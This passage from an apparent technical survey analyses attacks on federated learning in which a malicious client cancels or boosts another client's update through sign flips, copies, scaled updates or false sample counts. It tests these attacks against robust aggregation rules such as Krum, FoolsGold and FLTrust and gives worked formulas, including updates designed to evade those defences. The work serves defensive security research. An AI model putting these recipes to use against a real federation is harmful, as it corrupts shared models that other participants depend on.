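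Researchers still test defences against these simple attacks. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) includes a noise attack and one in which clients reverse their updates. *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* (2026), where "Byzantine" refers to participants that may send anything, combines a scaled reversal with noise. In its simulation of 20 participants, the malicious ones send −4 times the median of the honest messages. When there are several malicious participants, they also add a small perturbation, presumably so that their messages are not identical. The factor of 4 is an arbitrary choice for a stress test. The attack targets the group's median, so it does not reduce any particular participant's influence.

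The formula for full cancellation can also be applied to all the honest clients at once. In *MANDERA* (2021), malicious clients send −r times the average honest update. If r is the number of honest clients divided by the number of malicious ones, the aggregate is exactly zero and the model stops changing. With eight honest clients and two malicious ones, r is 4. This is the rule c = −p_v/p_a with the honest clients' combined weight in place of the victim's. In the four-client federation, the attacker would need a factor of −9 to cancel all the honest clients, compared with −3 for the victim alone.

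Blanchard and colleagues proved a more general result in 2017, which Blanco-Justicia and colleagues restate. If the server computes any weighted sum with fixed weights, a single client can make the result equal any vector T it likes. It sends

g_a = T / p_a − Σ (p_k / p_a) g_k

where the sum runs over all the other clients. The server multiplies this by p_a, which cancels everyone else's terms and leaves T.

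Full cancellation of one victim is a special case. If T is the sum the server would have computed from clients b and c alone, their terms drop out of the formula, leaving −(p_v/p_a) g_v as the attacker's update. The attacker then needs only the victim's update, whereas choosing T freely requires knowing or estimating every client's contribution.

The idea of scaling up an update to overcome averaging comes from attacks that plant a specific error in the model. Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), as summarised by Blanco-Justicia and colleagues, considered a single malicious client that aims to make the global model misclassify a chosen input. The client trains a local model to make this error and multiplies the resulting update by 1/p_a. The server's weight for that client, p_a, cancels this factor, so the malicious change enters the global model at full size.

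Bagdasaryan and colleagues used the same principle to replace the whole global model. García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues (2025), in *Krum Federated Chain (KFC)*, set out the derivation for n clients with equal weights and a server that multiplies the average update by a learning rate η:

1. The server adds η/n times the sum of the clients' updates to the global model.
2. The attacker computes the difference between the model it wants and the current global model, and multiplies it by n/η.
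3. The two factors cancel, so the server adds the entire difference.
4. Near the end of training, the honest clients' updates are close to zero, so the new global model is approximately the attacker's.

If several attackers take part, they divide the factor among themselves. *SoK* adds that clients usually don't know n or η and would have to estimate the factor by trial and error.

Under Bhagoji and colleagues' rule, an attacker with a weight of 0.1 would multiply its update by 10. To fully cancel the update of a victim with a weight of 0.3, the attacker would send that update multiplied by −10 × 0.3 = −3. This takes a shorter update than replacing the model because the attacker has to offset only one client's term.

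### What experiments have measured

No published paper appears to combine these parts into a pair of attacks on one client's net pull. Lewis and colleagues studied attacks that change the victim's assigned weight instead. Pejo and colleagues' Targeted Decrease attack comes closer, but it lowers the victim's contribution score. Its attacker also sees the other clients' updates, and it optimises its submission numerically instead of flipping a sign, with a constraint that keeps the global model's loss nearly unchanged.

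The net-pull formula follows from the averaging rule, so it needs no experiment to confirm it. But nobody seems to have measured how much worse a model gets on the victim's data when another client repeatedly sends −g_v or −3 g_v.

The evidence about copying is better. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) introduced the mimic attack that *SoK* describes. They tested it with 25 clients, 5 of which copied one honest client. With equal weights of 0.04, the copied client's net pull rises to 0.04 + 5 × 0.04 = 0.24, six times its normal value. Under plain averaging, the model reached 93.20 percent accuracy when the clients had similar data and 92.73 percent when they did not.

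A sixfold increase in one client's pull thus made little difference to overall accuracy, even where that client's data were unlike the others'. This is consistent with the earlier point that large models may be able to fit every client's data as long as no client has a net pull of zero or less. However, the comparison is between two kinds of data, not between an attacked and an unattacked model. Karimireddy and colleagues report accuracies of almost 99 percent without attackers, but in a different set-up with 20 clients and unequal numbers of examples per class.

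Several rules designed to resist malicious clients did much worse than plain averaging on the dissimilar data, and the worst reached only 37.33 percent. In *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025), too, copying was often the most damaging of five attacks on several robust methods, ahead of sign flipping.

Karimireddy and colleagues argue that a server cannot filter out a mimic, because it sends a copy of an honest client's update. That is true of any single submission. A server that looked for duplicates would find six identical vectors, although it could not tell from the vectors alone which client had computed the original. An exact flip instead produces two opposite vectors. The honest one will usually agree better with the other clients' updates, but it might not if the victim's data is very unusual.

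In both experiments, the copied client was chosen to damage the model, and overall accuracy does not show whether that client benefited. A direct test of either attack could give one client the only examples of two MNIST digits, then compare accuracy on those digits when another client is honest, copies the first client's update, flips it or cancels it.

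## What the attacker must know, and what false sample counts add

To cancel or reinforce a victim's update under federated averaging, an attacker needs to know the aggregation function, the ratio of the victim's weight to its own, and the victim's update for the current round. The function is usually easy to learn. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) points out that a service provider may publish its aggregation function to win participants' trust. Members of a consortium would normally agree on one before they start.

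A plain sign flip or copy works even if the attacker doesn't know the weights. Full cancellation requires their exact ratio, but a rough guess cancels most of the victim's update. If the victim has 300 samples and the attacker guesses 250, the attacker sends −2.5 g_v and leaves the victim with a net pull of 0.05.

The victim's update is much harder to get. It changes every round, so the attacker has to see it after the victim computes it and before submitting its own update. If the server waits for the slowest client, the attacker has time to submit last. But in an ordinary federation, clients send their updates only to the server and never see each other's.

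### Ways to get the victim's update

The server receives every update, so a corrupt employee could pass the victim's update to the attacker. This makes sense for someone who can read the updates but can't alter the aggregation, since anyone who fully controls the server could change the average directly.

Intercepting network traffic is unlikely to work. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues assume that federated systems encrypt all traffic between clients and server, as websites do. The attacker would have to break into the server or the victim's computer. An intruder on the victim's computer could change the update there.

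The obstacle doesn't exist in systems without a central server, because an attacker that is one of the victim's neighbours receives the victim's model during normal training.

In good-mouthing, the victim may be an accomplice and can give the attacker its update. Other accomplices are less useful because, like the attacker, they don't receive the victim's update.

The attacker could also guess the victim's update by training on similar data. Suppose again that every honest update has length 1 and every pair of updates has a cosine similarity of 0.5. The attacker uses its own honest update h as its guess and sends −3h. The model's progress on the victim's data falls by 0.20, from 0.65 to 0.45, but it also falls by the same 0.20 on the data of clients b and c, and by 0.40 on the attacker's own data. If the attacker had used the victim's real update instead, progress would have fallen by 0.35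 on the victim's data and still by 0.20 on the data of b and c.

A guess singles out the victim only if it resembles the victim's update more than it resembles the others'. If a guess of length 1 has a cosine of 0.9 with the victim's update, sending −3 times the guess reduces the victim's net pull to 0.03 but also adds a stray vector of length 0.13 to the aggregate. A drug company that has studied the same family of proteins as a competitor might be able to guess this closely, but a typical phone user would not know what another user's data look like.

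### Subtracting one's own part

Every client receives the global model each round, so it can compute how the model changed. That change equals the last round's aggregate, apart from scaling by the server's learning rate. An attacker knows what it sent, so it can subtract its own term from the aggregate.

In a two-client federation, this reveals the victim's update exactly. If the attacker has 100 samples and the victim 300, their weights are 0.25 and 0.75, and

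aggregate − 0.25 g_a = 0.75 g_v.

The result is one round out of date, which matters less than it might seem. Suppose the attacker cancels the victim's previous update in every round after the first. Writing g_v(t) for the victim's update in round t, the victim's total contribution over T rounds is

0.75 [g_v(1) + (g_v(2) − g_v(1)) + … + (g_v(T) − g_v(T−1))] = 0.75 g_v(T).

Everything except the last round's update cancels, provided the learning rate stays constant.

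With the usual four clients, the subtraction gives

0.3 g_v + 0.4 g_b + 0.2 g_c.

Infinitely many combinations of three updates have this sum, so the attacker can't tell which part came from the victim. If it cancels the whole sum, it cancels all three clients' updates. If b and c both become accomplices, they can subtract their terms too, which again leaves only the victim's. If only c joins, b's term remains alongside the victim's and is larger.

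Blanco-Justicia and colleagues suggest using the subtraction to estimate the sum of the other clients' updates, which is enough to replace the whole model. They expect it to work best near the end of training, when updates change little between rounds. Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, tested a cruder version in which fake clients send a large negative multiple of the global model's last change. It had little effect when the server used classical defences. Cao and Gong suspect the attack pushed the model in different directions in different rounds, so its effects partly cancelled out.

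A round that the victim misses could give more away. Without the victim, the server averages over 700 samples instead of 1,000. The attacker multiplies each round's aggregate by the number of samples, takes the difference and removes its own terms. This leaves

300 g_v + 400 × (change in g_b) + 200 × (change in g_c).

If the updates of b and c change by a tenth of their length between the two rounds, the error is at most a fifth as long as the victim's term. Early in training, or when clients train on small random batches, the changes may be large enough to make the error longer than the victim's term. The attacker also has to know who missed the round.

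### How much knowledge researchers assume

Most research on malicious clients concerns attacks on the whole model, and it often assumes the attacker has more information than a real client would. Fang and colleagues distinguish "full knowledge", where the attacker knows every client's data and local model, from "partial knowledge", where it knows the data and local models of only the clients it controls. They acknowledge that full knowledge seldom applies in practice, and use it to estimate the most damage an attack could do.

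Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, describe four types of attacker, based on whether the attacker knows the honest updates and whether it knows the aggregation function. They say an attacker who knows both has "limited practical significance", although earlier papers commonly assumed such an attacker.

Their results show that attacks on the whole model don't need this information. When the attacker couldn't see honest clients' updates, the attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 45.6 percent if the attacker knew the aggregation function and by 44.5 percent if it didn't. The attacker used honest data on its own devices to estimate what honest updates look like, and knowing what a typical one looks like is enough to harm everyone. Bad-mouthing requires knowing how one client differs from the rest, so these results don't show that it would work equally well without the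 victim's update.

Later researchers have been stricter about what they assume of the attacker. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, call it "notably impractical" to compromise enough genuine clients to learn about the others' updates. Their attacker sees only the global models but still defeats eight defences. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) treats an attack as realistic only if the attacker has no access to other clients' data or updates. In *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025), the weakest attacker doesn't know how many honest clients there are. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* argues that unrealistic assumptions, including an excessive share of malicious clients, have misrepresented how effective attacks are in practice.

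Some of these objections apply mainly to phones. Cao and Gong cite an estimate that an attacker would typically control about 0.01 percent of genuine clients in a large commercial system. In a consortium of five companies, a single dishonest member is 20 percent of the clients. It may also know its competitors' sample counts, but it doesn't see their updates, so an exact sign flip is best treated as an upper bound on what it could do.

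### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation lets the server compute the sum of the updates without seeing any single one. In a common design, each pair of clients agrees on a random vector, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. Each submission then looks like noise, but the random vectors cancel in the sum. For a weighted average, each client multiplies its update by its sample count before adding or subtracting the random vectors.

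This prevents a curious employee at the server from reading the victim's update, but every client still receives the global model. In a two-client federation, the attacker can subtract its own contribution from that model and recover the victim's update as easily as before.

Secure aggregation also hides the attacker's submission. *Detect & Score* (Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejo, 2025) points out that the server then can't use methods that inspect individual updates to detect malicious clients or score contributions. Without extra cryptographic checks, it can't shorten an update of −3 g_v or notice that two updates are exact opposites. Bad-mouthing therefore becomes harder to carry out and to detect. Good-mouthing with a willing accomplice becomes harder to detect but no harder to carry out, since the accomplice can still share its update privately.

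FedGT, an earlier method by Xhemrishi and colleagues, restores some of the server's ability to inspect clients. The server puts clients in overlapping groups and receives only each group's sum. If the groups containing one client repeatedly produce poor models, that client is probably malicious. Xhemrishi and colleagues tested a version that repeats this every round, with 15 clients training on CIFAR-10. They measured detection with the F1 score, which is 1 if the method flags every attacker and no honest client. When clients had similar data, the score was at least 0.96, but with dissimilar data and one attacker it was only 0.42. A related method that compares groups within and across rounds scored 0.72 in that harder case.

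The groups are designed so that the server can't work out any client's model from one round's sums. Xhemrishi and colleagues warn that this protection may weaken if the server combines sums from several rounds late in training, when each client's model barely changes. A missed round could expose the victim for the same reason.

### False sample counts

So far every sample count has been true. An attacker that lies about its count changes the assigned weights themselves.

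Suppose the attacker in the four-client federation reports 600 samples instead of 100. The total N becomes 1,500, the attacker's weight rises from 0.1 to 0.4, and the victim's falls from 0.3 to 0.2. The victim's net pull changes as follows:

| Attacker's submission | True count (100) | False count (600) |
|---|---|---|
| Its own honest update | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Copy | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Plain sign flip | 0.2 | −0.2 |

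In the first row, the attacker doesn't need to know the victim's update. However, the weights of b and c also fall by a third, so the false sample count alone doesn't single out the victim. It mainly gives the attacker's own data more influence, which may be all a dishonest company wants.

An attacker that flips the victim's update can report a false sample count instead of submitting the long vector that full cancellation would otherwise require. If the attacker reports 300 samples, it and the victim each have a weight of 0.25, so submitting −g_v cancels the victim's update exactly. A limit on update length doesn't prevent this, because the two updates are the same length. A count of 300 also doesn't look suspicious when client b has 400. A victim that takes part in a good-mouthing attack doesn't need a second client, since it can raise its own weight to 0.6 by reporting 1,050 samples.

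Wu and colleagues measured the effect of a false sample count with no malicious update. Ten clients trained in each round, and one reported three times its real count. On CIFAR-10 divided unevenly among clients, accuracy fell by 2.58 percent under federated averaging and by 3.2 to 3.79 percent under three related methods.

Shi, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested a larger false count that was harder to notice. All 20 clients claimed to have 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, but each attacker had only 100 and trained honestly on those. The server weighted all clients equally. With eight attackers, accuracy fell by about 20 percent under either of two defences that discard outlying updates. Attackers who instead reversed and enlarged their updates reduced accuracy by only 2 to 5 percent under the same defences.

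Neither experiment combined a false count with an update aimed at one client.

### Capping the reported counts

Portnoy, Tirosh and Hendler (2020), in *Towards Federated Learning With Byzantine-Robust Client Weighting*, proposed that the server cap the reported counts before computing weights. It works as follows:

1. The server assumes that at most a fraction α of the clients are malicious.
2. It chooses the largest share of the total weight, α*, that those clients may hold. A weighted median, for example, needs α* to be below one half.
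3. It replaces every count above a cap U with U. It chooses the highest U at which the largest clients, up to a fraction α of all clients, hold no more than α* of the weight.

Because the server checks the largest clients, the limit holds whichever clients are malicious, as long as there are no more of them than the server assumed. A journal version, *Towards Federated Learning with Byzantine-Robust Client Weighting* (2022), proves that the server meets the limit with the smallest possible total reduction in the counts.

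In the four-client federation, suppose the server allows for one malicious client and limits it to 30 percent of the weight. If the attacker reports 600 samples, the cap is 375, which lowers the attacker's weight from 0.4 to 0.3. The victim's weight is then 0.24. A plain flip gives the victim a net pull of −0.06 and a copy gives 0.54, compared with −0.2 and 0.6 without the cap.

Even when every client is honest, the cap can make the model learn less from the client with the most data. With the true counts of 100, 300, 400 and 200, the same limit requires a cap of 225. Client b's weight falls from 0.4 to 0.3 because 175 of its 400 samples no longer count towards it. Portnoy and colleagues acknowledge that a higher α can make training slower and less accurate, and that the choice of α affects fairness towards clients with under-represented data.

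The guarantee limits the attackers' total weight but does not protect a particular victim. If the attacker reports at least as many samples as the victim, capping can't make the attacker's count smaller than the victim's. Under plain averaging, a sign flip then always reduces the victim's net influence to zero or below, even if the cap is so strict that all clients have equal weight.

Portnoy and colleagues designed the cap mainly for more robust rules, such as the median. In one test, 100 clients shared 60,000 MNIST digits, and a single attacker claimed 10 million samples, giving it more than 99 percent of the weight. When the server trusted the counts, even the weighted median and a trimmed mean, which discards extreme values, did worse than random guessing. With the cap, both worked almost as well as without an attack.

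With plain averaging, the cap was much less useful. In three of the four MNIST attacks in the 2022 version, weighting all clients equally worked better than capping their counts. Portnoy and colleagues had set α* at 50 percent, so the attackers could still hold nearly half the weight. But without an attack, capped counts worked about as well as true ones, while equal weighting reduced accuracy.

The cap also depends on a realistic α. Cao and Gong note that an attacker can easily simulate many fake phones, each of which would get its own capped count. Inventing members would be much harder in a consortium of known companies.

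### Checking the counts

Wu and colleagues try to estimate a client's sample count from its training. A client that goes through its data once takes one step per batch, so its sample count is the number of steps times the batch size. The number of steps is roughly the total change in the client's model divided by the product of the learning rate and the average gradient. The steps don't all point the same way, so the client also trains a small network to predict a correction factor. If that factor looks implausible, the server uses its own estimate instead of the reported count. In their experiments, this kept accuracy close to its level with honest counts.

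The method relies on the client it is checking to compute the average gradient and the correction factor, and a client willing to fabricate its update could fabricate these too. A client could also repeat each of its 100 samples six times and take as many steps as an honest client with 600 samples.

A server could instead check whether an update is as precise as its sample count implies. When clients have similar data, the random error in a client's gradient shrinks with the square root of its sample count, so a client with 100 samples should have about 2.4 times as much error as one with 600. *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2023) therefore assumes that clients with more samples will agree more closely with the rest. A client that inflates its count then faces a stricter test, but so does an honest client with many samples and unusual data.

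*OPFL* (2026) proposes auditing the training itself. Each client commits to its training inputs and claimed gradients before it knows whether it will be audited, and a committee then checks the computation without seeing the raw data. This should catch a client that submits −g_v without doing the training to produce it. But OPFL does not check whether the data are genuine, so repeated samples or artificial data could pass. Bouaziz and colleagues have shown that an attacker can construct training data to imitate a malicious gradient.

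Another option is to stop using sample counts. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2026) learn the weights together with the model. Their method minimises a weighted sum of the clients' losses, which gives more weight to clients with low losses. If clients report those losses themselves, a dishonest one can gain weight by understating its loss instead of exaggerating its count.

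## Aggregation rules that set weights from the gradients themselves

Since 2017, researchers have proposed many aggregation rules that compare clients' updates and give suspicious ones less weight. These rules limit the damage a malicious client can do to the whole model, but they also make each client's weight depend on what the other clients send. An attacker can therefore change a victim's weight by changing its own update, which is impossible under federated averaging.

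The rules can be compared on a small example in which four clients with equal sample counts train a model with two parameters. The victim has unusual data and sends the update (0, 1), while clients b and c send (1, 0). The attacker's data resemble those of b and c, so its honest update is also (1, 0), but it can instead send (0, −1), a flip of the victim's update, or (0, 1), a copy. Plain averaging always assigns the victim a weight of 0.25. The victim's net pull, measured by the second coordinate of the averaged update, is 0.25 if the attacker is honest, 0 after a flip and 0.5 after a copy.

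### Krum

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proposed Krum, which uses one client's update each round and discards the rest. The server assumes that at most f of the n clients are malicious, and gives each client the score

s(i) = Σ ‖g_i − g_j‖²

where the sum runs over the n − f − 2 updates closest to g_i. The client with the lowest score wins, and ties go to the client with the smallest identifier. The victim's assigned weight is therefore either 1 or 0.

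Blanchard and colleagues designed Krum to ignore distant updates so that it would resist a form of good-mouthing they describe, in which one attacker helps another get its update chosen. This collusion would work if the server chose the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, which is the one closest to the average. If three honest clients send the numbers 0, 1 and 2, one attacker can send 37 and its accomplice 10. The average of all five numbers is then 10, so the server chooses the accomplice's update, although it is far from every honest one.

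If f of the n clients are attackers, the gradient Krum chooses provably points, on average, in roughly the right direction when n is greater than 2f + 2. Tolerating one attacker therefore takes at least five clients. The proof also assumes that honest gradients don't vary too much and are independent draws from the same distribution, which isn't true when clients have different kinds of data.

Suppose five clients send mutually perpendicular updates of length 1. The squared distance between any two updates is 2, so with f = 1 each client scores 2 + 2 = 4 and the tie-break decides which update is selected. If the attacker copies the victim's update, both score 0 + 2 = 2, and that update becomes the entire change to the global model. If the attacker flips the victim's update instead, the victim's score stays at 4, because it still has two neighbours at a squared distance of 2.

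To bad-mouth a client that Krum would otherwise choose, an attacker can copy a rival's update. This fails if enough honest clients agree. If three of the five clients send (1, 0), each scores 0, while the copied rival at (0, 1) scores 2 and still loses.

### The coordinate-wise median

Another approach is to treat each parameter separately. The server sorts the values that clients propose for that parameter and takes the middle one, or the average of the middle two if the number of clients is even:

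aggregate_j = median(g_1j, …, g_nj)

where g_kj is client k's value for parameter j. The trimmed mean is similar, but discards a fixed number of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest.

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) supports both the trimmed mean and the median with error bounds. If a fraction α of m clients is malicious and each client has n samples, the trimmed mean's error scales roughly as α/√n + 1/√(nm), which is close to the best any method can achieve. The median needs weaker assumptions but adds an error of about 1/n.

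Under the median, a client has no single assigned weight, since it may supply the middle value for some parameters and not for others. An attacker can change which parameters those are. If four honest clients send 1, 2, 3 and 4 for a parameter, and the victim is the one that sends 3, an attacker that sends 10 makes the median 3, while one that sends −10 makes it 2. One attacker can move the median only to a neighbouring honest value, but that value may be far away if honest clients differ widely.

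In the four-client example, the median is (1, 0) when the attacker is honest, so the model learns nothing from the victim. If the attacker flips the victim's update, the median becomes (0.5, 0), which still excludes the victim's direction. If the attacker copies the update, the median becomes (0.5, 0.5). Because the median already gives little influence to a client with unusual data, good-mouthing can increase that influence much more than bad-mouthing can reduce it.

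### The mimic attack and bucketing

In the mimic attack by Karimireddy and colleagues, the attackers first watch the honest clients for about one pass over the data to find the direction in which the honest updates vary most. They then copy a client whose updates point furthest along that direction, so the server receives extra copies of an extreme client's updates. Because the attackers need to see the honest updates, *SoK* classes the attack with those that rely on eavesdropping or collusion.

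With five attackers among the 25 clients in the experiment, Krum scored each client by summing the squared distances to its 18 nearest neighbours. If every pair of honest updates were a squared distance D apart, an ordinary client would score 18D. The client whose update the attackers copied would have five neighbours at distance zero and score 13D, so Krum would choose it every time.

The accuracies below are percentages on MNIST digits. In the "dissimilar" case, Karimireddy and colleagues sorted the images by digit before dividing them among the honest clients.

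| Rule | Similar data | Dissimilar data | Dissimilar, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 93.20 | 92.73 | 92.67 |
| Krum | 90.36 | 37.33 | 53.15 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 90.80 | 64.27 | 78.60 |
| Geometric median | 92.92 | 78.93 | 91.17 |
| Centred clipping | 93.16 | 91.53 | 92.56 |

The geometric median is the vector with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Centred clipping starts from a guess at the average and measures each update's deviation from it. Any deviation longer than a set radius is shortened to that radius. If the server fixes the guess and the radius before the round, another client can't change the coefficient that scales the victim's deviation. The attacker's own update can still offset or reinforce the victim's effect on the aggregate.

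Some robust aggregation rules lose accuracy even without an attacker. Karimireddy and colleagues made some digits much rarer than others and gave clients different digits. With only honest clients, plain averaging reached 98.75 percent accuracy, Krum 89.90, the geometric median 82.60 and the coordinate-wise median 80.36. The models trained with the last three rules had learned only the two or three most common digits.

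Their remedy, bucketing, adds a step before the robust rule:

1. The server shuffles the clients and divides them into groups of s.
2. It averages the updates within each group.
3. It applies Krum, the median or another rule to the group averages.

The expected squared distance between two honest group averages is 1/s of that between two of the original honest updates. With s = 2, Krum normally gives each member of the winning pair a weight of one half. The pairs change every round, so a client with unusual data has a better chance of being included.

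However, bucketing lets one attacker contaminate a whole group. Five attackers among 25 clients send 20 percent of the updates but may contaminate 5 of the 13 groups, or 38 percent. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) also argues that an unlucky shuffle may not make the groups any more alike, so bucketing isn't guaranteed to help in any given round. It proposes nearest-neighbour mixing (NNM), which replaces each update with the average of the updates closest to it. In the paper's experiments, NNM consistently estimated the average of the honest updates with less error than bucketing did.

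No rule of this kind can fully solve the problem. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that if a fraction δ of clients may be malicious and honest gradients typically differ from their average by ζ, some error proportional to δζ² is unavoidable in the worst case, because the server can't tell malicious clients from unusual honest ones. They also proved that this error is avoidable for models large enough to fit every client's data at once, because honest gradients then become more alike as training proceeds.

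### Weighting by agreement with the aggregate

A server can keep every update but give more weight to those that agree with the group. In a simple version, it computes the plain average ḡ and then sets

weight_k = max(0, cos(g_k, ḡ)) / Σ_j max(0, cos(g_j, ḡ)).

An update that points against the average gets no weight. In the example, this gives:

| Attacker sends | Victim's cosine with the average | Victim's assigned weight | Victim's net pull |
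|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), honest | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| (0, −1), flip | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1), copy | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Under these rules, both attacks change the victim's assigned weight. The copy multiplies the net pull by five, compared with two under plain averaging, because the victim starts from a weight of 0.10 and the copy makes the victim's update look more normal.

Agreement weighting reduces the flip's downside for the attacker. Under plain averaging, the flip shrinks the aggregate to (0.5, 0), which slows the model's progress on everyone else's data. Under agreement weighting, the victim and the attacker both receive no weight and b and c share all of it, so the aggregate is (1, 0). An attacker whose data resemble those of b and c therefore gets the model it wants without the slowdown.

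The attacker can even keep its own weight. If it sends (1, −1), its honest update minus the victim's, the average is (0.75, 0) and the victim still gets zero weight. The attacker gets a weight of 0.26, so the victim's update enters the aggregate with a net coefficient of −0.26.

Ebron, Zhang and Yang (2023), in *Identifying the Truth of Global Model*, developed a more elaborate version called FedTruth. The server looks for an aggregate Δ* and weights p_k, adding up to one, that minimise

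Σ g(p_k) d(Δ*, Δ_k)

where Δ_k is client k's update, d measures distance and g is a function that controls how distance affects the weights. Clients close to the aggregate get more weight, and the aggregate is itself the weighted average. Ebron and colleagues argue that this uses every client's work, whereas Krum wastes all but one update per round, and that it needs no trusted data. They assume that attackers control at most half the clients in a round.

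Computing the weights and the aggregate from each other can amplify small differences. Suppose the server repeats the simple cosine rule, comparing the updates with the newly weighted average each time. If the attacker behaves honestly, the victim's weight falls from 0.10 to 0.036, then to 0.012, and eventually to zero. If the attacker copies the victim, the clients form two balanced pairs and the victim's weight stays at 0.25. FedTruth uses a different formula, so these numbers don't apply to it directly, but any rule with this feedback must avoid giving a slight majority complete control.

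In *A Reputation Mechanism Is All You Need* (2020), the server weights updates by reputation and sends clients with lower reputations a less complete version of the aggregated gradient. If an attacker could lower a competitor's reputation in such a system, the competitor would lose influence and also receive a worse model.

### FoolsGold

Unlike the rules so far, which reward agreement between updates, FoolsGold penalises it, because its designers wanted to stop one attacker from joining under many identities, known as sybils. In *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) reasoned that sybils send similar updates because they share a goal, while honest clients send more varied ones because they have different data.

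They demonstrated the problem on MNIST with ten honest clients, each holding all the examples of one digit. Under ordinary federated learning, the model recognised 96.5 percent of the 1s. Adding one attacker that labelled 1s as 7s lowered this to 60.7 percent, and two attackers lowered it to zero, while accuracy on the other digits fell only from 90.2 to 88.8 percent. This comes close to measuring bad-mouthing, since one honest client held all the correctly labelled 1s. The attackers never saw that client's update and needed only pictures of the same digit.

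FoolsGold computes its weights as follows:

1. The server finds the cosine similarity between every pair of clients, by default using the sum of each client's updates so far. It considers only the parameters that matter most to the model's output.
2. It records each client's highest similarity to any other client, v_i.
3. If client j's highest similarity is greater than client i's, the server multiplies their similarity by v_i/v_j when scoring i. This "pardoning" step protects honest clients that happen to resemble a sybil.
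4. Each client's score is α_i = 1 − (its highest remaining similarity). The server divides all scores by the largest.
5. It replaces each score with κ(ln[α_i/(1 − α_i)] + 0.5), limits the result to between 0 and 1, and multiplies the client's update by it. The constant κ is usually 1.

The last step makes most weights either 0 or 1. With κ = 1, a rescaled score below 0.38 becomes 0 and one above 0.62 becomes 1.

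In the two-parameter example, the victim scores 1 if the attacker is honest or flips the victim's update, and 0 if the attacker copies it. Clients b and c always score 0 because their updates are identical. When the attacker copies the victim's update, all four clients therefore score 0, and the rescaling in step 4 divides by zero.

A slightly more varied federation avoids this. Suppose all four honest updates are at right angles, so everyone has a weight of 1. The results are then:

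| Attacker sends | Victim's assigned weight | Victim's net pull |
|---|---|---|
| Its honest update | 1 | 1 |
| Flip | 1 | 0 |
| Copy | 0 | 0 |

The copy was a good-mouthing attack under the other rules, but here it removes the victim's weight. The flip leaves the victim's weight at its maximum, but the attacker also keeps full weight, so the flip still cancels the victim's net influence. Pardoning doesn't help the copied victim, because the victim's and attacker's highest similarities are equal.

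The attack also works if the attacker disguises the copy with noise, as described earlier. The noisy copy has a cosine of 0.71 with the victim's update, so both clients score 0.29. If any other client is unlike everyone else and scores 1, the victim's weight becomes 0. When the server compares sums of past updates, the attacker could instead copy the victim's previous update each round, because after many rounds their sums would differ by only one round's update.

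Fung and colleagues saw an accidental version of this. In a test on network intrusion records with 23 honest clients and one attacker, FoolsGold wrongly treated an honest client as colluding with the attacker. The model became worse at recognising that client's class of traffic.

Willing accomplices can avoid the penalty with a method that Fung and colleagues describe for sybils, adding a noise vector to one update and subtracting it from another. A good-mouthing victim could send g_v + e while the attacker sends g_v − e. If e is perpendicular to g_v and has the same length, the two updates have a cosine similarity of zero, so both keep full weight, and their sum is 2g_v. Comparing only the important parameters makes this harder, because noise elsewhere in the model no longer hides the similarity.

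FoolsGold performed well against the attacks it was built for. It stopped 990 sybils in a system with ten honest clients, and with five sybils it kept the attack's success rate below 1 percent however much the honest clients' data overlapped. Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that averages several selected updates, failed once sybils exceeded a third of clients and tended to remove honest clients with dissimilar data. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) confirmed that FoolsGold resists sybils much better than federated averaging, but noted that comparing every pair of clients takes a lot of computation in large systems.

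FoolsGold did worst against a single attacker, because there was no accomplice whose gradients resembled the attacker's. Fung and colleagues therefore recommend combining it with another defence. In a small consortium, a lone dishonest member may be a more likely threat than a colluding group.

### FLTrust

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, argue that comparing clients with each other will always be unreliable because any of them might be malicious. In their method, the server collects a small clean dataset, often fewer than 100 examples, and trains on it each round to produce its own update, g_0. It then:

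1. gives each client a trust score, TS_k = max(0, cos(g_k, g_0));
2. rescales every client's update to the length of g_0;
3. averages the rescaled updates with weights TS_k / Σ_j TS_j.

Within a round, the victim's raw trust score depends only on its own update and the server's, but its share depends on everyone's scores because the shares add up to one. If the server's data represent all four clients well, so that g_0 points in the direction (3, 1), the victim's trust score is 0.32 in every case, and b and c score 0.95 each.

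| Attacker sends | Attacker's trust score | Victim's share | Victim's net pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), honest | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| (0, −1), flip | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| (0, 1), copy | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| (0.87, −0.5), mixture | 0.66 | 0.11 | about 0 |

The flip increases the victim's weight, because the server discards the flipped update and divides the attacker's weight among the other clients, including the victim. The attacker also can't reduce the victim's weight much by earning more trust. Even a perfect trust score of 1 leaves the victim with 0.098, compared with 0.10 when the attacker is honest.

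The attacker can do better with the mixture in the last row, which combines its own direction with a smaller component against the victim. The mixture is close enough to g_0 in direction to receive more than a fifth of the weight, and the component against the victim cancels the victim's contribution. So FLTrust largely protects the victim's assigned weight from a single attacker, but not the victim's net influence on the aggregate.

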